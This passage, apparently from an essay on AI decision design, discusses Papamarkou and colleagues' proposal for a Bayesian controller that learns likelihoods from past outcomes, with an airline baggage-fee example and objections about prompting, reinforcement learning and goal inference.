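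Papamarkou and colleagues suggest that the controller can learn the likelihoods from past cases with known outcomes, so nobody has to write them by hand. Suppose half of an airline's customers want the cheapest flight, but 80% of those who ask about baggage fees do. A question about fees then multiplies the odds that a customer wants the cheapest flight by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. The controller can calculate this without an estimate from a language model.

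The premise about the model's own updates is weaker than it was, because it rests largely on tests of older models. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on that premise, because a controller would still make the losses explicit and record why the system acted.

One objection Papamarkou and colleagues discuss is that ordinary prompting already works well, with little evidence that it needs an explicit Bayesian layer. They accept this for short, low-stakes tasks, but expect a controller to become more useful as tasks grow longer and sources of evidence become correlated. However, a program with poor likelihoods also does worst under these conditions, because errors multiply and correlated evidence is easy to count twice. They recommend tempering and cautious pooling of evidence for this reason. Their examples are design sketches rather than tested systems. Murphy found that their update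 rule did worse than prompting, but the experiment used rated likelihoods instead of ones learned from outcomes, so the full proposal is still untested.

Another objection is that other methods, such as reinforcement learning, can produce good decisions without explicit probabilities. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that probabilities help a system decide whether more information is worth acquiring, and that they let a designer change the penalty for a mistake without retraining the system.

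The most serious objection for goal inference is that the controller only moves the difficulty into the likelihoods. Papamarkou and colleagues propose learning the likelihoods from outcomes, which works well for software, where a test shows whether the code runs. It could also work for a fixed question, such as whether a traveller cares more about price or speed, if the airline has records of what its customers wanted. But an assistant that proposes new goals during a conversation has no past cases of those goals to learn from. For the customer who wants a lavender cake with edible flowers, the likelihood still has to come from the language model.
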